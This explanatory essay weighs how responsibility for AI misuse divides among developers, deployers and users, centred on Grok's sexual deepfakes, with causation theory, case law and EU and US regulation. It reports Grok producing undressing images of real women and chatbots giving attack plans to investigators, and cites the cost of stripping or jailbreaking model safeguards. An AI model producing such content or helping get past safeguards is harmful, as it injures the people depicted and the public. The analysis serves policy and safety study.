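People who lack the skill to make a deepfake can ask someone who has it, which makes skill less of a barrier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 discussions on 4chan's request board and found that 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake. Other users then made the pictures and posted them. Grok produced the same kind of pictures on request, but faster than those volunteers and for far more people at once.

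Communities with different rules and habits can also use similar tools to harm different people. 4chan users mostly asked for pictures of people they knew, describing them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Website A allows deepfakes only of people who meet its criteria for being well known, so its victims are mostly public figures. About 6 percent of the Grok images showed a public figure whom the classifier recognised.

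Earlier research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that some people make these pictures for money, and others out of curiosity, for revenge, or to humiliate and silence someone. These groups are likely to respond differently to the same obstacle. A subscription fee is a business expense to someone who sells the pictures, but it may deter someone who is merely curious, particularly if paying links their credit card to the request.

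The effort that misuse takes can greatly change how common it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 percent of a million users would like to make a sexual picture of someone they know. If they have to install and adapt an open model, perhaps 2 percent of those 10,000 people manage it, or 200 people. If they only have to type one line under a photo, perhaps 90 percent do it, or 9,000 people. The misuse rate is 45 times higher, although the model's abilities and the users' wishes are the same. The rate might be close to zero in a hospital that uses the same model to prepare teaching images, under staff accounts that managers can inspect.

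The unskilled minors whom Kamachee and colleagues count among the makers of these images are probably the group most easily deterred by extra effort. Deepfakes now often target people within a school. The 4chan requests for pictures of classmates fit this, although some of those classmates may be university students. None of the Grok samples recorded the requesters' ages. Bouchaud found teenagers among the victims, mostly girls who had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Men then replied with sexual requests. So there is good reason to think minors make a meaningful share of these images, but we can't tell from the Grok and forum data how large it is. If it is large, payment and age checks may prevent more harm among minors than among adults, because few 14-year-olds have their own credit card.

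### The limits of a deployer's control

xAI could change what Grok posted on X within days because every request passed through its own computers. Its slowness was a choice or a failure of organisation, since the commissioner found that the main technical measures came more than ten days after the companies say they learned of the problem. A deployer can raise or lower the misuse of a capable model enormously, but only where it controls access.

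The effect of deployers' choices also depends on what training has made possible. Musk's post and the free public replies could increase the number of requests, but the pictures were convincing because the model could keep a face recognisable while changing everything below it. If Grok had failed to preserve the women's faces, the same millions of requests would have produced far fewer images that anyone could mistake for them.

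## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

People who disagree about who is responsible for a deepfake are often answering different questions. One is whether there would have been less harm if a company had chosen differently. Another is how much of the harm is due to the company's choice and how much to other people's. A third is who should face consequences for the harm, such as paying compensation or going to prison.

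Responsibility for a crime doesn't always depend on having made a difference to it. A shop that lawfully sells a kitchen knife to a murderer may have made a difference, but hardly anyone would punish the shopkeeper. A lookout at a bank robbery may make no difference if nobody comes and the robbers never need a warning, but courts still convict lookouts.

### Sharing out an overlap

When two safeguards overlap, even perfect data doesn't settle each party's share of responsibility. Suppose that a developer can filter its training data and a deployer can screen requests, and that the number of harmful images people make in a month depends on which of them acts.

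| Safeguards in place | Harmful images |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Filtering only | 30 |
| Deployer controls only | 20 |
| Both | 10 |

Filtering alone prevents 70 images, and deployer controls alone prevent 80. Together they prevent 90 rather than 150, because 60 of those images are ones that either safeguard would stop without the other. Only filtering stops another 10, and only the deployer's controls stop the remaining 20.

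The dispute is over who gets credit for the 60 images that either measure would prevent on its own. If the developer acts first, filtering prevents 70 images and the deployer's controls prevent another 20. If the deployer acts first, its controls prevent 80 and filtering prevents another 10. Filtering could therefore get credit for anywhere from 10 to 70 images, even though nobody disputes the figures in the table.

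The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of choosing in 1953, which is to average each party's contribution over every possible order:

Filtering: (70 + 10) / 2 = 40

Deployer controls: (80 + 20) / 2 = 50

The results, called Shapley values, add up to the 90 images prevented. With two safeguards, the method splits the overlap equally. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a party that never makes a difference must get nothing, and parties that always contribute equally must get equal shares. When two separate problems are combined, each party's share must be the sum of its shares in the two.

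These conditions are reasonable for accounting, but they don't show how the harm came about. Averaging gives equal weight to both orders, even though a developer finishes training before any deployer screens a request. It also ignores cost, so an equal split of the overlap might seem unfair if filtering were cheap and screening required hundreds of staff.

The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. Suppose neither company acts and there are 100 harmful images. If the misusers, without whom there would be no images, count as a third party, the same averaging assigns 45 images to them, 30 to the deployer and 25 to the developer. The developer behaved the same way when only the two companies counted, but its share was 40 images.

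Overlap also gives each company an excuse. If the deployer screens requests, a developer that doesn't filter adds only 10 images, and if the developer filters, a deployer that doesn't screen adds only 20. Each can call its own safeguard a minor extra. But if both rely on the other and neither acts, the result is 90 additional images, three times what those two figures would suggest. Judging each company on the assumption that the other does its job would therefore excuse most of the harm. (Safeguards can interact in the opposite way too, as when two developers' filters prevent more together than separately because blocked users have nowhere to go.)

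Nobody has all four of these numbers for a real model. In the Grok episode, the deployer changed its controls but not the model, while the Stable Diffusion comparison concerns a change in training with no deployer in control. To learn how training and deployer controls interact, researchers would have to vary both on the same model.

### When another model would have served as well

Under the usual "but-for" test, a choice caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that choice. The test gives a strange result when models are interchangeable.

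Suppose two companies publish open-weight models, A and B, that are equally good at writing malicious software and equally unprotected. An extortionist uses A to break into a hospital's computers. Without A, he would have used B and stolen the same files, so A's release made no difference to the hospital. The same reasoning would have cleared B's developer if he had chosen B, so each company avoids blame because the other was just as careless.

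The Minnesota Supreme Court faced this problem in a 1920 case, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, in which a fire blamed on the railway had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the destruction, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a more general test, under which conduct is a cause of harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Model A meets this test because the extortionist's plan and the hospital's weak security were enough to produce the harm when combined with Model A, but not without it. Model B was not used, so it contributed nothing.

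Wright's test gives the intuitive answer about who contributed to the break-in. It is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard on A, because the regulator wants fewer break-ins and the safeguard would not have prevented this one. The but-for test is the right one for that decision, provided the regulator also considers what would happen if both companies had to add safeguards.

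According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. Any one of the four companies could offer the excuse that a refusal from its own chatbot would have changed little. That may be true of each company, but refusals from all four might still have made a substantial difference.

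The finding doesn't show that even the four together would make a difference. The investigators obtained plans but carried out no attacks, and a would-be attacker might have written an equally good plan without AI. Juelich also interviewed former members of the militant group Boko Haram, who told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. Their accounts are better evidence of terrorists using AI than a test by officials, but use alone doesn't show that an attack would have failed without it.

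Few AI models are probably perfect substitutes for each other. A second model may be slower or need a more expensive computer, and a person who has to look for it may lose interest. Across thousands of users, a safeguard on the first model will then prevent some misuse even if most people switch. A developer therefore can't prove that its safeguard is useless by showing that one determined criminal would have switched.

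The but-for test creates another difficulty when a victim sues. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had acted properly. Suppose that a filter would have prevented 30 of every 100 deepfakes, and no one can tell which victims it would have protected. Each victim can show only a 30 percent chance that the filter would have helped her, so all of them lose. If the filter would have prevented 70 of every 100, all of them can meet the standard, including the 30 it would not have protected. A developer could therefore owe nothing for omitting a filter that would have prevented 49 of every 100 deepfakes, but owe damages to all 100 victims for omitting one that would have prevented 51.

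Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs recover damages without identifying whose product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over harm from a drug that their mothers had taken in pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the women couldn't show whose product their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Victims of AI misuse often have the same trouble identifying the product, since they can seldom tell from a deepfake which model made it. But AI models, unlike the drug, differ in their safeguards. Dividing the cost by market share would charge a developer with strong safeguards as much per user as one with none, which would reduce the incentive to build them.

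### The cat-out-of-the-bag argument

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which a developer could use against safeguards in general. According to this argument, safeguarding a new model burdens honest users and protects nobody, because misusers can always go back to an unprotected one.

Their main reply is that friction, meaning the extra time and trouble a safeguard causes, stops some people even when it can't stop everyone. They cite a 2023 article by Smith for the Hudson Institute, which says legal sales rose 11 to 14 percent after pirate links were removed. They also cite 2017 work by Danaher and others, which found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines moved pirate sites down the results.

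These studies support the general claim that inconvenience changes behaviour, but developers can't use them to estimate how much misuse a safeguard would prevent. A rise in legal sales doesn't show how much piracy fell. If people buy 100 copies of a film and pirate another 100, a 12 percent rise in sales means that at most 12 percent of the piracy became purchases. If they pirate 400 copies, the same rise accounts for at most 3 percent. Some pirates may also have given up without buying anything, and sales figures wouldn't record them.

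Someone who can't find a pirated film can rent it for a few dollars, but there is no lawful version of a sexual picture of a classmate. The lack of a lawful substitute could make people try harder to get the picture, because nothing else will satisfy them, or it could make more of them stop, because they have to break a rule knowingly rather than without much thought. The piracy research doesn't settle which effect is larger.

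The studies also concern search engines, which most people use. A search engine that hides a link makes the pirated copy harder to reach for nearly all its users, whereas a developer that filters one model leaves other models as easy to reach as before. A closer equivalent to the search engine is a hosting platform that removes harmful models, or several developers acting together. The evidence on such removals is discouraging, since deepfake activity on other forums rose after MrDeepfakes closed, although a general boom in AI images may have hidden some benefit.

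A better reply may be that old models become outdated. An unprotected image generator from 2022 can't make a convincing video, so anyone who wants one needs a newer model, whose developer can still choose whether to protect it. The popularity of Wan 2.x for sexual video suggests that many people move to better tools as they appear. This reply fails when the old tool is good enough. Offenders in dark-web communities were still using variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 two years after its filtered successor came out.

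Kamachee and colleagues add that early choices by large companies persist, because other people build on them. Their example is LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions that its makers introduced in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and the makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train Stable Diffusion models that people still use. This history is a good reason to clean a dataset before publishing it. It also partly supports the other side, because the late cleaning did not change the models that already existed.

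The group also says that safeguards help lawmakers write rules against circumventing them. Someone who has collected pictures and retrained a model to get around its protections will have more trouble claiming that he didn't think about it than someone who typed a single request into an app. A weak safeguard can make it easier to hold a misuser responsible, even where it fails to prevent the misuse.

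If every developer accepted the cat-out-of-the-bag argument, each careless release would become an excuse for the next. Decisions based on marginal risk alone have the same weakness. Kamachee and colleagues call the argument a pretext for a race to the bottom. Some of the companies that make it may be sincere, and it may be correct about a particular model at a particular time. But the argument is a prediction about what users will do, so a developer who relies on it should have some evidence for it.

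### The user's free act

Even if a developer's choice did make a difference and no other model would have served, there is an old argument that only the user is responsible for the harm. In the classic account, *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that people looking for the cause of a harm trace events backwards and usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. If one man drops a lit cigarette in the bracken and another pours petrol on the dying flames, the second man caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the cigarette.

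By this reasoning, a person who asks for a sexual picture of his colleague is responsible in the same way as the man with the petrol, because he knew what he was doing and nobody made him do it. The principle is also valuable because, if every toolmaker had to answer for what customers chose to do, nobody could sell cars, cameras or word processors, and customers would have to let companies supervise much of their lives.

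The argument is weaker when users act less freely or with less information. Many of the people who make these images seem to be minors, whom most legal systems hold less responsible than adults. Some users may not realise that a picture they treat as a joke is illegal where they live.

Someone who makes a crime possible can be liable for the resulting harm even when the criminal acted freely. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was exactly the risk that locking the door would have guarded against. The American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, contains a similar principle. If a person's conduct is negligent because someone else is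 likely to act in a certain way, that person can still be liable when the other does so, even if the act is a crime.

Under these rules, the question becomes whether the developer had a duty to guard against the misuse. The decorator had such a duty because they had taken charge of the house, whereas a passer-by who noticed the open door would have owed the owner nothing. A company that trains a model to change the clothes on a photographed person while keeping the face recognisable, and offers it to anybody, looks more like the decorator than does a company that only sells chips to an AI developer, which looks more like the passer-by.

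In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station argued that the teenagers were responsible for their own recklessness, but it had created the incentive to hurry, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it. Musk's post of himself in a bikini and Grok's free public replies also drew people towards foreseeable behaviour, though Musk did not invite anybody to undress a stranger in the way the station had invited listeners to race.

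### How foreseeable is foreseeable enough

A company with many users can expect some of them to misuse its product, but that alone doesn't make the company blameworthy. Carmakers can predict roughly how many drunk drivers will use their cars, yet few people think carmakers should pay for every crash those drivers cause.

The Just Security essay *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that a tool's good uses are no defence when the harmful use is foreseeable, the harm is severe and proportionate controls could reduce it. It points out that explosives have legitimate uses, yet companies may not sell them freely to consumers. It compares Grok to a product with a defective design and says the system "collapses the distance between intent and harm".

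Grok meets these conditions fairly easily. Its misuse was foreseeable from how the product worked, whatever people were mostly doing with it at the time. Kamachee and colleagues cite two warnings from 2025. The news site 404 Media had reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X, and RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, had said that Grok's "spicy" video setting would lead to sexual abuse. In November 2025, before the craze began, the group also counted Reddit discussions of xAI's Grok Imagine. It accounted for 12.7 percent of the sexual discussions in their sample, but this was only 0.58 times its share of the ordinary ones, far below the ratio for Wan 2.x. An executive who looked only at these figures might have felt reassured.

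It is less clear whether the fault lay in training. The essay treats the model's capability as the legal cause of the images and calls for regulators to intervene at the level of the model. But Grok had been able to make such images for months, with much less misuse. The winter's events better fit the essay's description of an "ungated generation pathway" to unlawful content. A company can close such a pathway without retraining the model, and xAI partly did so on X.

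According to the essay, the same reasoning should also apply to models that write malware, impersonate people, produce targeted disinformation or explain how to make dangerous substances. It seems to fit some of these cases better than others. Impersonating a particular person resembles the Grok case, and a company can refuse to clone a voice without proof of consent. Disinformation and much hacking resemble phishing, where a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from an honest one. A control that blocked most of this misuse would also block much ordinary work, so it would be disproportionate.

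The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which discusses the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, argues that guardrails are the part of the system for which developers can most fairly be held to account. Capability sets the upper limit of the threat, it argues, but developers can test whether a model will help with harmful requests and improve its refusals from one release to the next. This is sensible for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers. For open weights, it could make a developer answer for guardrails that outsiders can remove in an afternoon, while leaving out decisions about training data that are harder to undo. The article recognises part of the problem, since it also questions whether a dangerous model without robust guardrails should be released at all.

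In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed instead placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. This doesn't require calculating shares of causation. For images requested through a hosted app, that party is usually the deployer. For an open-weight model, it may be the developer, who can alter the model once before millions of people copy it. For a modified model whose description advertises its purpose, it may be the hosting platform, which only has to read the page and take it down.

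Hosting platforms have sometimes been slow to remove harmful models even after complaints. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting by 404 Media that, for nearly five months, Hugging Face kept hosting models for making sexual images of real people despite repeated requests to remove them. A platform that has received a specific complaint can no longer say it didn't know which of its many models were harmful.

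A party that can easily prevent harm isn't necessarily the most to blame, and blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent. A court can order a developer to pay part of a victim's costs without making the user any less guilty.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. They must all have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, though developers of open-source models are largely exempt from these last two duties. None of these four duties requires a developer to filter its training data or train a model to refuse harmful requests.

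The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks that developers must always consider, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Sexual deepfakes are not among the four, and the computation used to train many image generators was far below the threshold.

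The rules for people who modify models also depend on computing. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, as a rough guide, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. That threshold has little to do with how dangerous the modified model is. Removing a safeguard takes far less computing, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a filtered language model took less than 0.1 percent of the original amount. A hobbyist who strips the protections from a model and uploads the result would therefore not normally become its developer under the guidelines.

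Regulators enforce the Act, which doesn't provide compensation. Victims can seek it under a separate product liability directive adopted in 2024. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that companies put on the market after that date, so it won't apply to the models behind the harms described so far.

The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it under certain conditions. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, though the manufacturer may be able to recover money from that party.

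It is uncertain how far this will help victims of misuse. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A child pressing the wrong button is an obvious example. Deliberate abuse of another person is a harder case, and a manufacturer will say that the product was not defective because it did what the user asked. The victim must also have suffered damage that the directive covers, which includes medically recognised psychological harm but not humiliation alone.

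Open weights complicate liability further. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This should protect a student who shares a model, but a large company that gave its weights away may also claim the exclusion. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially can become liable as its manufacturer, which could include the maker of an undressing app built on an open model. The hobbyist who made the underlying variant for free would probably not be liable.

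Rules for online platforms also fit this kind of harm awkwardly. The Digital Services Act conditionally protects companies that host other people's content. A Just Security essay argues that such rules assume the platform provides the tools and users provide the content, which isn't the case when the platform's own model makes the image. According to the essay, the British regulator Ofcom has treated Grok as subject to the Online Safety Act's design duties, which apply before any particular image exists.

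### American law

The United States has no general law of this kind, so a lot depends on state law and on how courts extend older rules. Arkansas has one of the most direct statutes. Its Act 827 of April 2025, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer of image generation technology over deepfakes that a user made with it, if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards".

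Much will depend on which precautions courts consider reasonable. A court that asks only whether a safeguard existed might accept a filter that users of an open model can switch off, but it might want filtered training data or some resistance to tampering if the safeguard had to work after release. Developers disclose so little about either of these measures that a court might have to order them to produce records to find out what they did. Kamachee and colleagues warn that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for academics and small developers than for large companies, so a single standard could be unfair.

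The federal Take It Down Act, by contrast, concerns publication. It covers AI-made images as well as real ones and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A developer whose model produced the image has no duty under the act unless the company also runs such a platform.

Victims can also bring a claim of defective design. In many states, they must show that the company could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design. Training decisions suit this test rather well because developers can train a second version of a model on filtered data, as researchers have done with language and protein models. The filtered version is an alternative design, and comparing it with the original provides evidence of how much risk filtering would have removed and how much useful ability the model would have lost.

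American courts have allowed some claims about product design to go ahead in preliminary rulings. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court ruled that the law protecting websites from liability for other people's content didn't block a claim about the feature's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot sued, and a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that design claims could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Neither case concerned a user who set out to harm somebody else.

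In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the group by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the companies, ruling that offering a service to the general public and failing to remove terrorists from it was not enough to count as aiding the attack. Because the family's claim required knowing assistance, the ruling leaves room for victims to argue instead that a company designed a dangerous product, even if it didn't mean to help anyone misuse it.

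In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair brought that argument to court over the Grok images. She sued xAI in New York, saying that Grok had produced sexual images of her and that its design was defective. Her case is closer to the question of developers' responsibility than *Lemmon* or *Garcia*, because the alleged harm came from images that other users deliberately requested. But xAI both trained the model and offered it to the public, so a judgment against it would not necessarily settle what a developer is liable for when a stranger runs its model.

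### Predicting the first major attack

All these arguments rely on the empirical claim that developers' choices affect who gets hurt. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich try to state versions of that claim that events could prove wrong. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur.

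Casper explained the group's thinking to the Harvard Gazette. An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds that resemble those in some AI laws. Casper said that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards, as reported by Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

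This expectation bears directly on developers' choices, but testing it requires a definition of "poor safeguards" set in advance. After an attack with a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor because they had just failed. One solution would be to judge safeguards by how much it cost to defeat them before the attack. FAR.AI put this cost at $58 for one model and more than $14,000 for others, so a researcher could set the threshold now at, for example, $5,000. An attack that used a closed model above that threshold would then count against Casper's expectation.

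An attack using a weakly protected or open-weight model would be weaker evidence that safeguards affect terrorists' choice of model if many people already used such models. Suppose these models account for 20 percent of all use of sufficiently capable models. If safeguards made no difference to terrorists, there would be about a 20 percent chance that the first major AI-assisted attack involved one of them. If safeguards mattered a lot, the chance might be 80 percent, or four times as high. If these models accounted for half of all use and the 80 percent figure stayed the same, the chance would be only 1.6 times as high.

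Even a correct prediction would not settle the but-for question. Investigators might establish that the attackers used an open-weight model and still not know whether the attack would have succeeded with a search engine, or with a closed model and a few more days of effort. Investigators would learn more from records of failed attempts, such as the attackers trying a protected model, giving up and moving to another. A closed model's developer might have such records, but nobody keeps central logs of what people do with downloaded weights.

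There may also never be an attack that tests the predictions. The CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026) expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It lists propaganda and recruitment as likely to be among the most important uses. A slightly more persuasive video or a better translated appeal might contribute to many small attacks, none approaching 50 casualties. Developers' choices could matter a good deal then too, but there would be no single event to trace back to them.
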